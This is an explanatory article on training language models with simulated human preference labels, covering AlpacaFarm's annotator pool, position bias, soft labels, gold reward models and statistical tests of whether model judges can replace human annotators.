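# Aligning fine-tuned language models with simulated human preferences

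## From a pretrained model to preference training

Preference training comes late in a language model's development, when the model can already write fluent text and answer requests. It adjusts the model according to judgements of which of two answers to the same request is better. In the original form of the method, people make these judgements, while with simulated human feedback a second model makes them. The second model may be a language model prompted to choose between the two answers, or a large reward model, which assigns each answer a score. Simulated feedback makes experiments cheaper and easier to repeat, because human judgements are slow and expensive to collect and vary between groups of people.

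### What imitation teaches

In pretraining, the first stage, a model processes a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. It picks up grammar, facts and many styles of writing, but the skill it learns is continuing a document. Given a question, a pretrained model may well continue with more questions, because many web pages contain lists of questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) calls the pretraining objective misaligned because it differs from the objective of doing what a user asks, helpfully and safely. Making the model larger is not enough to fix this. Human evaluators in that OpenAI project preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to those of the purely pretrained GPT-3, which has 175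 billion parameters.

The next step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on instructions paired with example answers. Each update raises the probability the model gives to the example answer, token by token. The calculation is the same as in pretraining, and only the text differs. After thousands of examples, the model replies to requests instead of just continuing them.

In imitation training, each example shows one acceptable answer but not how other answers compare with it. The training signal depends only on how probable the model found the example's tokens, so a harmless rewording and a factual error can produce the same loss. The examples also come from someone else, so the model's own characteristic mistakes may never appear in them. Comparing two of the model's own answers addresses those mistakes, and a person can often recognise the better answer without being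 able to write it.

As one would expect from this, Ouyang and colleagues' judges liked the models with preference training on top of SFT best, followed by the SFT model, GPT-3 with a few worked examples in its prompt, and plain GPT-3. That ordering alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because the winning models had also used much more human labour. The same labour spent on more example answers might have done as well. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) give some reason to doubt this. In *AlpacaFarm*, a Stanford framework for simulating human feedback, they saw little or no gain from increasing the number of example answers from 10,000 to 52,000.

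### The preference pair

The data for preference training consist of tuples (x, y₀, y₁, z), where x is an instruction, y₀ and y₁ are two answers sampled from the SFT model, and the label z (0 or 1) is the index of the better answer. The two answers usually differ because the model defines a probability distribution over answers, and each answer is a separate draw from it.

Dubois and colleagues assume that the label depends on a reward function R(x, y), which measures how good the annotator finds answer y to instruction x. The label indicates the answer with the higher reward, R(x, y_z) > R(x, y_{1−z}), but they allow it to be partly random, as when the same person chooses differently on another day. Researchers observe only the labels, not R. Each label carries at most one bit of information, so 10,000 of them are a modest basis for reconstructing what people value in an answer.

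Four terms recur from here on.

The *policy* is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution π(y | x) over answers y to a prompt x. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trying actions and receiving numerical scores for them.

The *reward* is that score, a single number for one answer to one prompt. The annotator's true reward, R, is hidden, so training can only optimize a learned reward, which is estimated from the labels.

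*Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how far the policy has moved from the SFT model. It is the average of ln(π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)) over answers drawn from the trained policy, measured in nats. A policy identical to the SFT model has a divergence of zero. A policy that always gives one answer, which the SFT model gives one time in a hundred, has a divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. Ouyang and colleagues subtract a penalty of this kind from the reward during training, because the learned reward becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the answers that people compared.

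*Win rate* is the share of test prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to that of a fixed reference model. A win rate of 50 per cent means the two models are on par. Win rate depends on the choice of judge and reference model, and it does not measure how much better the preferred answer was.

### One instruction, start to finish

Dubois and colleagues give "What are the five most common causes of stress among people?" as an example instruction. They used it for testing, but we will imagine here that it belongs to the preference data.

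The SFT model answers the instruction twice. For example, one answer might name five causes in a single sentence, while the other explains each cause but stops after four. A human or simulated annotator reads the instruction and both answers, then returns one digit to mark the preferred answer. The data doesn't include the annotator's reasons, such as completeness, tone or length. The instruction, the two answers and the digit form one tuple in a dataset of thousands.

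The most common approach next trains a reward model to score preferred answers higher than rejected ones. The policy then answers new, unlabeled instructions, the reward model scores the answers, and each update makes high-scoring answers more probable, subject to the KL penalty. Other methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the preference pairs.

In the test, the trained model and the reference model answer the same instructions, which are not in the training data, and a judge picks the better answer to each one.

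On the stress question, the SFT model gave one sentence that listed work, money, relationships, health and family. After training with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, the model gave a numbered list of pressure at work, money problems, an unhealthy lifestyle, unhappiness at home and uncertainty, with a sentence explaining each. Many readers would pick the second answer, but it may not be more correct, since nothing in it shows the first to be wrong. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) published the same pair of answers when it announced the project, and conceded that it did not know how much of the improvement came from style and how much from factual quality.

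### The human pipeline and its price

AlpacaFarm simulates a procedure that goes back to InstructGPT, a family of models that Ouyang and colleagues trained from GPT-3. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, selecting them with a screening test. The training procedure had three steps.

1. The contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. This dataset held about 13,000 prompts.
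2. For a set of 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine model answers per prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so one sitting yielded from 6 to 36 of them. OpenAI trained a reward model on the comparisons.
3. The SFT model then trained with PPO against that reward model, on 31,000 further prompts that needed no human labels.

The procedure worked well by its own measure, as contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85 per cent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that it fits a model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to human values at large.

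Outsiders had trouble building on the result because companies that sold such models published little about how they trained them. Dubois and colleagues mention that OpenAI turned out to have used reinforcement learning with PPO for only one of its instruction-following models, Davinci003. Its predecessor, Davinci002, already performed well without it, so some researchers began to wonder whether reinforcement learning mattered at all. Settling such a question requires training the same starting model by several methods and comparing the results, and every comparison requires human judgements.

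Dubois and colleagues selected 16 crowdworkers from an initial 34 and paid them a median of $21 an hour. Labeling 10,000 preference pairs was a one-time cost of $3,000. Judging a single trained model on 805 test instructions cost $242, and that cost recurs with every new model because each gives new answers. Evaluating forty variants of a method would therefore cost nearly $10,000. The simulated judge costs about $12 per thousand comparisons, so the same forty evaluations would cost under $400. Simulated training labels cost $6 per thousand, compared with $300 for human labels.

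### What AlpacaFarm contains

AlpacaFarm has three parts, one for each obstacle that Dubois and colleagues identified.

The first is a set of simulated annotators that supply the labels z. They are commercial language models, including GPT-4, used in 13 different set-ups, with some random noise added to the training labels. The second is an automatic evaluation that reuses the simulated annotators, without the added noise, to compute win rates against Davinci003 on 805 instructions from five public test sets. The third is a collection of reference implementations of PPO and several rival training methods, so that new methods can be compared with competently tuned ones.

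The training instructions come from Alpaca, an earlier Stanford dataset of 52,000 instructions with example answers. Dubois and colleagues split 42,000 of them in proportions similar to InstructGPT's and kept the other 10,000 for future work.

| Split | Instructions | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 10,000 | Fine-tune the pretrained model (Meta's LLaMA 7B) on example answers |
| Preference | 10,000 | Sample two answers each and collect a label |
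| Unlabelled | 20,000 | Supply fresh prompts for methods such as PPO |
| Validation | 2,000 | Tune settings during development |

Every preference method starts from the same SFT model, so differences in final win rate reflect the method and its settings. According to Stanford CRFM, the whole simulated process takes 24 hours and costs $200, compared with weeks and thousands of dollars with crowdworkers.

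### Two uses that pull apart

Cheap labels can serve two quite different purposes, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

One purpose of simulated preferences is to compare training methods before paying for human labels, and AlpacaFarm was designed for this. Dubois and colleagues train models with each method on simulated labels and rank them with the simulated judge, then train models with the same methods on human labels and rank those with human judges. The simulation succeeds if the two rankings of methods agree. They state that their goal is not to produce a good model from simulated data, so the models trained on simulated labels can be mediocre, and a researcher may throw them away. The researcher then runs the chosen method again on human data.

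The other purpose is to produce a model that people will use, with no human relabelling afterwards. The finished model has to satisfy real users, and how the methods rank doesn't matter. Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, credit Bai and colleagues (2022) with the first case of reinforcement learning from AI feedback. In that work, a language model supplied the labels for harmlessness and people supplied those for helpfulness.

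These purposes call for different annotators. A simulator for comparing methods should reproduce human inconsistency, including errors, because methods differ in how they cope with noisy labels. Labels for training a released model should be as accurate and consistent as possible. Dubois and colleagues had to replace their noisy annotators with a single consistent one before simulated training produced a model that people preferred to the SFT model, and Stanford CRFM still called this kind of transfer brittle and inferior to retraining on human preferences. So even if a simulator ranks methods correctly, its labels may not be good enough to train a product.

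AlpacaFarm also assumes access to an annotator model much more powerful than the one being trained. This was easy in 2023 for an academic group with a 7-billion-parameter model and a GPT-4 account, but Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that a developer at the frontier has no stronger model to use.

By 2026 the second use had become common among developers who publish their recipes for open models. *Jais 2* (2026) used a frontier language model to judge its more than 200,000 preference pairs, and *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b to score candidate answers. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) collected no human preference labels, for lack of resources. Human judgement often still plays an indirect part. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained the judging model partly on human preferences.

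## How a simulated annotator produces a preference label

Show many people the same instruction and the same two answers, and some share of them will pick the first. A human preference label is a single draw from that probability. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats AI feedback as a substitution at this point: a model's probability, P_AI(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x), takes the place of the human one, and the rest of training carries on as before. (The symbol ≻ means "preferred to".)

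Researchers usually obtain this probability by prompting a language model to read both answers and name the better one, or by running each answer through a large reward model and comparing the scores.

### Prompting a language model

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, built their prompt from four parts.

1. A preamble describes the task and what counts as a good answer.
2. Worked examples, which are optional, show other pairs with their labels.
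3. The sample consists of the instruction and the two answers.
4. A closing string such as "Preferred Response=" makes the label the natural next token.

The closing string lets the model label by continuing text, as it did in pretraining. For the earlier question about causes of stress, the third part would contain the question, the one-sentence answer and the numbered list, and the model would continue with "1" or "2".

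Lee and colleagues tested which changes brought the labels closer to human ones. A detailed preamble, like the guidelines given to human raters, helped with summaries of Reddit posts but made little difference for helpful dialogue. Asking for reasoning first also helped with summaries, and less reliably with other tasks. This takes two calls to the model. The first prompt ends with a request to explain which answer is better, and the second includes that explanation before the usual closing string. Worked examples helped only in judging harmlessness, and eight of them cut agreement on summaries from 77 to 70 per cent. The best prompt for each task raised agreement by one to three percentage points over the plainest prompt, whereas replacing the smallest annotator model with the largest raised it by 15 points on summaries.

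Dubois and colleagues included worked examples in AlpacaFarm's prompts, which made each prompt long and expensive. To spread the cost, they put up to five pairs of answers in one GPT-4 call, and they found during development that 20 would fit without much loss of quality. They numbered every component to keep the five instructions and ten answers in a full batch distinct, and laid out some of the examples in the same batched format. They also wrote two versions of each prompt, because some Alpaca instructions come with a separate input, such as a passage to edit, and others don't.

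The model replies in text, which a program must convert to a 0 or a 1. Dubois and colleagues had the most trouble with ChatGPT, which often replied that neither answer was better and that the choice depended on personal taste, even though the prompt told it to choose. They found two remedies. One is to make tokens such as "Neither" and "Both" less likely and the tokens the program looks for more likely, but this can interfere with any reasoning the model writes before its verdict. The other is to ask for a JSON object with a short explanation in one field and true or false in the next.

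Some failures, such as those caused by a model's safety mechanisms, are harder to repair. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports no result for Llama-3 on conversations about harmful content because too many of its replies were invalid. Missing labels do more damage than the same number lost at random would, because close calls and dangerous topics are the most likely to go missing.

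### Which answer comes first

The verdict can also depend on the order in which the answers appear. Dubois and colleagues noticed that their annotators often favored the first answer, and Lee and colleagues found that this position bias was worst in small models.

He and colleagues measured the effect of answer order on samples of 1,000 test pairs with known human labels. They ran each pair twice, once with the human-preferred answer first and once with it second. An unbiased annotator would agree with the human label equally often in both runs. Averaged over eight open models and three tasks, agreement was 63.0 per cent with the human-preferred answer first and 69.3 per cent with it second.

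That average hides a larger effect. Averaging their figures for each task separately gives a clearer picture.

| Task | Human-preferred answer first | Human-preferred answer second |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 56.9% | 76.2% |
| Helpfulness | 65.7% | 70.0% |
| Harmlessness | 67.5% | 59.0% |

The last row shows the opposite pattern because the harmlessness prompt asked for the *more harmful* answer. The annotator had to name the answer that people rejected, so its bias toward the second answer helped when the rejected answer came second. The bias therefore raises some numbers and lowers others, and partly cancels out in the overall average. Llama-3.1-70B was the most extreme case. On summaries, it matched the human label 94 per cent of the time when the human-preferred summary came second and 28 per cent of the time when that summary came first, so it picked the second summary about five times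 out of six.

He and his colleagues suspect that the models handle long prompts poorly and give more weight to the answer nearest the closing question. Their figures support this only partly. The gap was wider for summaries than for helpfulness answers, even though helpfulness answers tend to be longer, and Qwen2-7B favored the *first* answer on all three tasks. AlpacaFarm's annotators also favored the first answer, so the direction of the bias seems to vary with the model and the prompt, and it would be unwise to correct for just one direction.

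There are two common remedies for an annotator's bias toward answers in one position. Dubois and colleagues randomized the order of each pair. The bias still produces wrong labels, but the errors are random and no longer favor any particular kind of answer. Lee and colleagues ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. This doubles the number of calls, but a pair whose verdict changes with the order ends up near 50–50, which correctly marks it as undecided.

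### Soft labels from token probabilities

Averaging requires labels that can take values between 0 and 1. Lee and colleagues get them from the probabilities that the model assigns to its next token, before it writes anything. Suppose the token "1" has probability 0.54 and the token "2" has 0.36, with the remaining 0.10 spread over everything else. The soft label for the first answer is then

P("1") / (P("1") + P("2")) = 0.54 / 0.90 = 0.6,

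and the second answer gets 0.4. If the run in reverse order gives the same answer 0.8, the average is 0.7.

A soft label preserves the difference between probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99, which would both produce the same hard label. It also removes the parsing problem, since the program reads two probabilities instead of prose. But the researcher needs access to token probabilities, which not every commercial model provides. A soft label of 0.7 also reflects the annotator model's confidence, which may be far higher than that of a group of people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists overconfidence among the faults of an AI judge that can distort training.

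### Ratings turned into pairs

An annotator can also give each answer its own score, and a program can derive the pairs from the scores. The best-known dataset of this kind is *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), which contains answers to 63,967 instructions. For each instruction, four models drawn at random from a pool of 17 each wrote an answer. GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The prompt defined each score, required a rationale, and included all four answers together so that GPT-4 would rate them by the same standard. The mean of the four scores is the answer's overall score.

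The four answers to each instruction make six possible pairs, or 383,802 for the whole dataset. Cui and colleagues count 340,025, presumably because two answers with equal scores form no pair. A second conversion, by Tunstall and colleagues, keeps only one pair per instruction. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that the highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred one and the rejected one is drawn at random from the other three. An answer that averages 4.5 may therefore be paired with one that averages 4.25 or 1.5, and the pair doesn't show which. Human labels can lose the same information. AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers could mark an answer as only slightly better, and did so for about 18 per cent of pairs, but Dubois and colleagues merged these with the rest.

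Another weakness of UltraFeedback is that GPT-4, which scored the answers, was also one of the 17 models that wrote them. Dubois and colleagues found that simulated annotators favor answers from their own underlying model, so GPT-4's answers may have received higher scores than they deserved.

In a study by He and colleagues, ten models scored single answers from 1 to 10 and separately chose between the two answers in a pair. Labels derived from the scores matched human labels more often than the direct choices did, for every model and task with a reported result. GPT-4 had both the smallest margin, 0.1 percentage points on helpfulness, and the largest, 23 points on harmlessness. Some advantage is to be expected, because the order of the answers can't bias a model that reads them one at a time. But two answers can get the same whole-number score, which can't happen with a forced choice. If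 the count left out these ties, it would also leave out many of the hardest pairs and overstate how well ratings match human labels.

Cui and colleagues recommend scoring several answers in one prompt instead. They trained one reward model on scores from these joint prompts and another on overall scores that GPT-4 gave to one answer at a time. The first model did better on one of four datasets of human preferences (65.2 per cent accuracy against 62.0) and about as well on the others. The joint prompts also scored four aspects separately, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the gain came from the joint prompts, the separate aspects or both.

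Ratings can also be soft. Lee and colleagues took the probability P(i) of each score from 1 to 10 and calculated the weighted mean, s = Σ i·P(i). If the probabilities are 0.2 for a score of 6, 0.5 for 7 and 0.3 for 8, the answer gets 7.1. They rescaled s to between −1 and 1 and used it as the reward during training, without comparing pairs of answers.

### Letting a reward model define the truth

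*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) treats the scores of one large reward model as the true quality of a language model's answers. This let the researchers track true quality throughout training, which no prompted annotator offers and which would have been too expensive with human judges.

This gold reward model had 6 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it on contractors' rankings for InstructGPT. It is a language model with an extra output layer that returns a single number. For each label, the policy writes two answers to the same prompt, the gold model scores both, and the answer with the higher score is marked as preferred. Gao and colleagues made 100,000 comparisons this way and set aside 10 per cent for testing. They used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

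Under this rule, the same pair always gets the same label, and if answer A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. People and prompted models that sample their replies don't reliably meet either condition.

The alternative is to draw the label at random, with a probability that depends on the difference between the scores. In the Bradley–Terry model, the usual assumption, answer y₁ wins with probability

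P(y₁ ≻ y₀) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₀)),

where r₁ and r₀ are the gold scores. A difference of 0.2 gives 55 per cent, a difference of 1 gives 73 per cent and a difference of 3 gives 95 per cent. Errors then fall mostly on close pairs, as one would expect from people. The amount of noise depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score makes the labels more consistent, while marking the higher score gives the same labels on any scale.

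Gao and colleagues tried sampling the labels, but the results were noisier, so they settled on a fixed rule that always prefers the response with the higher gold score. This rule discards the gold model's confidence, since score differences of 0.01 and 3 produce the same label. This made the proxies' scores miscalibrated, and Gao and colleagues rescaled them after the experiments.

Experiments that use a gold model treat its scores as the true measure of quality. If the model scores long answers too highly, the experiment counts length as quality, and nothing inside the experiment can expose the mistake. This hardly matters for studying how training behaves when it optimizes for an imperfect copy of a fixed target. But a gold model is no better a guide to what people want than the human data behind it.

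### Thirteen annotators and a coin

Dubois and colleagues built AlpacaFarm's pool of 13 simulated annotators to reproduce the inconsistency of human annotators. A single GPT-4 prompt at temperature 0, which removes random variation from its replies, can't do this. Five of the annotators run on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on Davinci003. Those that share a model differ in the number of worked examples, the batch size or the output format. One GPT-4 prompt explicitly asks the model to prefer long answers, and another asks it to prefer short ones. All 13 annotators sample their replies at temperature 1.0, so the same annotator can give a different verdict on a second run.

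Many of the 13 annotators in the pool give similar verdicts. Dubois and colleagues compared them and found that most of the variation came from the underlying model. The verdicts fell into three clusters, one for each model.

The simulation then adds random error, which leaves 25 per cent of the training labels reversed. For each pair, a coin toss decides whether the pool judges it. If not, a second toss supplies the label, which matches what the pool would have chosen half of the time. The share of labels that stay the same is therefore ½ + ½ × ½ = ¾.

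The effect on accuracy is easy to work out. Without added noise, the pool agrees with the majority vote of three crowdworkers on 65 per cent of pairs. A noisy label agrees with that vote either when the pool was right and its label survived, or when the pool was wrong and chance reversed it:

0.65 × 0.75 + 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.4875 + 0.0875 = 0.575.

Reversing a quarter of the labels lowers agreement from 65 to 57.5 per cent, which halves the margin over the 50 per cent expected from guessing. More generally, if *a* is the original agreement and *f* the share of reversed labels, the new agreement is ½ + (a − ½)(1 − 2f).

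However, the noise does not change which answer is more likely to be chosen. It changes the probability that the pool chooses an answer from *p* to 0.25 + 0.5*p*, which is above one half exactly when *p* is. Dubois and colleagues therefore argue that the noisy and clean annotators express the same underlying preferences. Detecting a preference from noisy labels requires roughly four times as many of them, because the noise halves the margin between the two answers.

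Flipping labels at random is a crude model of human error because it reverses obvious cases as often as close ones, whereas a crowdworker will seldom prefer an answer that ignores the instruction to one that follows it. Labels sampled from gold scores are more realistic in that respect. Dubois and colleagues chose the 25 per cent rate because it was the lowest they tested at which too much optimisation made the trained model worse, as happens with human labels. It isn't an estimate of how often people make mistakes.

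### What the labels cost

The coin flips also explain why AlpacaFarm's savings differ between its two kinds of simulated label. A thousand human labels cost $300. Crowdworkers received $250 of that, or $0.25 per pair, and the crowdsourcing platform's fee presumably accounts for the rest. A thousand of the pool's own labels cost $12, which is 25 times cheaper. A thousand training labels cost $6, which is 50 times cheaper, because a coin flip decides half of them without a model call.

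The labels get cheaper in the step from 25 to 50 because half of them contain no judgement, so the step isn't a gain in efficiency. Clean labels cost twice as much, but someone who only wanted to learn the pool's preferences would do better with them because they would need about a quarter as many.

The introduction to the AlpacaFarm paper gives a different saving, 45 times, which doesn't exactly match either annotator. In slides for a talk later in 2023, Dubois and colleagues gave prices of $14 per thousand simulated labels and $2,000 per thousand human labels, a ratio of more than 140. The $300 figure for human labels is more credible than the $2,000 one because it agrees with the payments they report. Lee and colleagues estimated that their own simulated labels were more than ten times cheaper than human ones. All of these are 2023 prices for 2023 models.

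### Annotators in 2026

Both kinds of prompted label are still in use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes AI annotators as producing either pairwise preferences or scalar scores. For the 2026 models mentioned earlier, *Jais 2* reports using pairwise preferences and *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* reports using scalar scores. Both developers used a single judge rather than a pool like AlpacaFarm's, which makes sense because extra disagreement isn't useful when building a product.

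A newer form is the rubric, a written list of criteria that a judging model uses to check an answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents rubric-based rewards as a way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks whose answers a program can't verify.

Labels also stay in use for years. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) ran experiments on UltraFeedback, so its results depend on scores that GPT-4 gave in 2023. It also used Preference Dissection, a smaller dataset in which people and 32 language models labeled 5,240 examples, but it trained only on the human labels.

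## How closely simulated preferences match human ones

A simulated annotator can resemble people in one respect and differ from them in another, so a single score can't show how well it can replace them. Dubois and colleagues measured AlpacaFarm's annotators in three ways. *Agreement* is the share of pairs on which the annotator's label matches the human majority's choice. *Variability* is how often a new label from an annotator differs from the majority of its other labels for the same pair. They also compared *style*, meaning how often the annotator and people pick long answers or answers with lists.

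### The people behind the human labels

To recruit crowdworkers, the paper's five student authors gave 34 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers a 25-question qualification test. They built the test by labeling a shared set of answer pairs and choosing 25 on which most of them agreed. They hired the 16 workers whose answers were closest to their own, all with more than 70 per cent agreement. The instructions mentioned helpfulness, natural language, accuracy and aesthetic taste, but workers were ultimately to go by their own preference.

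This selection makes the human standard tidier than an ordinary group of people would be, because anyone who often disagreed with five Stanford students never took part. During the study, Dubois and colleagues also compared each worker's labels with GPT-4's. They dropped one worker, along with all of that worker's labels, for matching GPT-4 only about half the time. Guessing would give the same rate, so this person may well have been clicking at random. But GPT-4 was also one of the models under evaluation, and removing people who disagree with it raises its agreement with those who remain. One worker in 16 probably didn't change much. (The paper's discussion of limitations gives the number of crowdworkers as 13.)

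### Agreement, variability and style

AlpacaFarm's pool matched the majority vote of three crowdworkers on 65 per cent of pairs. A fourth crowdworker matched that vote on 66 per cent, and the best single GPT-4 prompt matched it on 68 per cent.

These figures are low, given that guessing would produce 50 per cent agreement. Both answers in a pair come from the same SFT model, and some pairs differ only in punctuation, so the two answers are often about equally good. The pool predicts the vote about as well as another crowdworker would, but this doesn't show whether the vote picked the better answer.

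To measure variability, Dubois and colleagues took several labels for the same pair from one source, held one out and compared it with the majority of three others. A source that always gives the same label scores 0, and one that chooses at random scores 0.5. The human labels came from different crowdworkers, so the human score includes both differences between people and inconsistency within one person.

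The scores are easier to interpret with a little arithmetic. Suppose that a source picks its favored answer with the same probability *p* on every pair. The majority of three labels is then the favored answer with probability

m = p³ + 3p²(1 − p),

and a fresh label differs from that majority with probability

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)m.

With *p* = 0.8, *m* is 0.896 and the variability is 0.26, which is what Dubois and colleagues measured for the pool. Reversing a quarter of the labels lowers *p* to 0.65, and the formula then gives a variability of 0.43, which is also what they measured. The last column of the table shows the value of *p* that fits each source.

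| Source of labels | Agreement with human majority | Variability | Implied *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPT-4 prompt at temperature 0 | 65% | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| Pool of 13 annotators | 65% | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| Crowdworkers | 66% | about 0.35 | 0.73 |
| Pool with added noise | 57.5% (calculated) | 0.43 | 0.65 |

Human variability is about halfway between the simulated pool's variability with and without noise. By that estimate, reversing about 12 per cent of the labels would have matched human variability. AlpacaFarm reverses 25 per cent, so its training labels are noisier than human ones.

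People chose the longer of two answers 62 per cent of the time, and the pool did so 64 per cent of the time. When only one answer contained a list, people chose it 69 per cent of the time and the pool 63 per cent. Dubois and colleagues conclude that models trained on either kind of label will develop similar habits. That seems reasonable for length, but people and the pool could choose the longer answer at similar rates without choosing it in the same pairs. People might choose long answers for their extra content, and the pool for their padding. A faithful simulator should share people's preference for length, but anyone measuring whether a model has improved has to correct for it.

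### Why the highest agreement can make a worse simulator

Imagine an annotator that always gives the answer most people would choose. No other annotator could have higher expected agreement, yet its variability would be zero. If people split 73 to 27 on every pair, this annotator would match a vote of three people 82 per cent of the time, whereas a real crowdworker would match it only 65 per cent of the time. It would predict the crowd very well and resemble none of its members. (The gap shrinks if most of the disagreement comes from a few near toss-ups, because nobody can predict those.)

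The single GPT-4 prompt agreed with people as often as the pool did, but its labels varied less than a third as much as people's did. Dubois and colleagues point out that a reward model can easily imitate such consistent labels. Experiments that use them therefore make learning from human labels look easier than it is, and in AlpacaFarm they were misleading about how long training can safely continue.

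A label can also differ from the human majority either because it is erratic or because the annotator's usual preference is different, and agreement does not separate the two. To isolate the second cause, Dubois and colleagues compared the majority of four simulated labels with the majority of four human ones. They differed on 38 per cent of pairs for the clean pool, 35 per cent for the noisy pool and 33 per cent for one of the best GPT-4 prompts. Dubois and colleagues describe these values as low. People score zero on this measure only because the human panel is compared with itself. Two separate panels of crowdworkers would probably differ on 30 per cent of pairs or a little more, so the simulated majorities are closer to human ones than they look.

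The measurements are also imprecise. The noisy pool scored three points higher than the clean one, even though random reversals can't be expected to bring the pool's majority closer to people's. That gap is probably due to chance, and the differences between 65, 66 and 68 per cent agreement could just as easily be.

### Agreement beyond chance in newer judges

Raw percentages are hard to compare across tasks. If 90 per cent of answers are harmless, two annotators who label at random in those proportions will agree 82 per cent of the time. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, therefore advise researchers to report chance-corrected agreement instead. The usual form is *kappa*,

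κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Cohen's kappa compares two annotators. Fleiss' kappa covers larger groups in which everyone labels every item, and Krippendorff's alpha (α) also works when different people label different items. AlpacaFarm randomized the order of the answers, so chance agreement there is about 50 per cent. The pool's 65 per cent corresponds to a kappa of 0.30, and the extra crowdworker's 66 per cent to 0.32.

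Judges built on 2026 models can score higher, though on different tasks. Chowdhury, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations*, had three experts decide whether each of 43 suggestions for improving a website was useful. GPT-5.4 judged the same suggestions and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.40 with the experts' majority. It approved too many, and adding one sentence telling it to be conservative raised kappa to 0.48. GPT-5.5 reached 0.59.

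The experts had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.38 when they worked independently, and 0.72 after they debated their disagreements and changed nine labels. Chowdhury and colleagues treat the second figure as the ceiling for a judge and report that GPT-5.4 reached 67 per cent of it. But the experts were no longer independent annotators after the debate, so 0.72 is weak evidence of how well a fourth expert would have matched the other three. The sample also has only 43 suggestions, so a single changed verdict moves kappa by about 0.05, and two or three verdicts account for the whole gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

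In a much larger sample, the prompt strongly affected how well a model's ratings matched human ones. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy* (Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues, 2026) used 1,941 chatbot replies from simulated shopping conversations, each rated by three people on a scale from 1 to 5. When the open model Qwen 3.5 9B rated toxicity from a short rubric, its alpha against the average human rating was −0.40, worse than chance. With the longer guidelines that the human raters had received, its alpha was 0.76.

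Llama 3.1 8B scored low on toxicity because it partly reversed the scale, on which 5 meant *not* toxic. Reversing its ratings raised its alpha from −0.54 to 0.39 without any change to the model or the prompt. The Qwen models instead gave nearly every reply the same few scores. Longer guidelines helped all four models with toxicity but had mixed effects on ratings of bias and personalization. An agreement figure therefore applies only to one combination of model, prompt and task, and researchers who change any of them need to measure it again.

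### Testing whether a model may replace a person

These numbers don't show how much agreement is enough. Statistical tests for replacing annotators use the human annotators as the benchmark, as AlpacaFarm did informally with its extra crowdworker. The Alternative Annotator Test (Alt-Test) leaves out each person in turn and checks whether the model agrees with the remaining people about as well as that person did. The Statistical Turing Test checks whether replacing a person with the model leaves the group's agreement about the same, so it rejects a model that raises agreement too much.

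Both tests require the same people to label every item, which is rare in crowdsourcing. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement.

1. Draw items at random, with replacement, and three human labels for each.
2. Make a second set of labels in which the model's label replaces one of the three.
3. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for both sets and subtract the human value from the mixed one.
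4. Add the loss of agreement that the researcher will accept, by default a tenth of the human disagreement (1 − α).
5. Repeat this several hundred times. The model passes if the result is above zero in at least 95 per cent of the repetitions.

MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences between pairs of answers, is the closest case to AlpacaFarm. Its human alpha is 0.28, so the test allows alpha to fall by 0.1 × (1 − 0.28), or about 0.07. Replacing one label in three with Gemini 3.1 Pro's raised alpha to 0.33. Labels from GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.24, which is within the allowed loss before accounting for statistical uncertainty. Labels from the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B lowered it to 0.12, well outside the allowed loss.

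Across 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, 18 models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset when prompted to reason first. The count rose to 95 when Omar and colleagues tried up to five prompts for each model and kept the best, which is a generous way to count. The dataset mattered more than the prompt. Every model passed on one dataset, and none passed on four others, including one on loneliness where people agreed almost perfectly (alpha of 0.90).

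Most real datasets have no correct answers to check the test against, but one collection of images does. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that labeled those images at least as accurately as an average person, eight passed the test. All 36 less accurate combinations failed.

For preference labels, the main difficulty is that people can agree too little to provide a meaningful benchmark. In most datasets where people compared generated outputs, alpha was below 0.2. In simulations, a model that labeled at random began to pass the test once human alpha fell below 0.1, because there was little agreement left for it to reduce. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. AlpacaFarm's figures imply an alpha of roughly 0.2 to 0.3 between individual crowdworkers, barely above that threshold.

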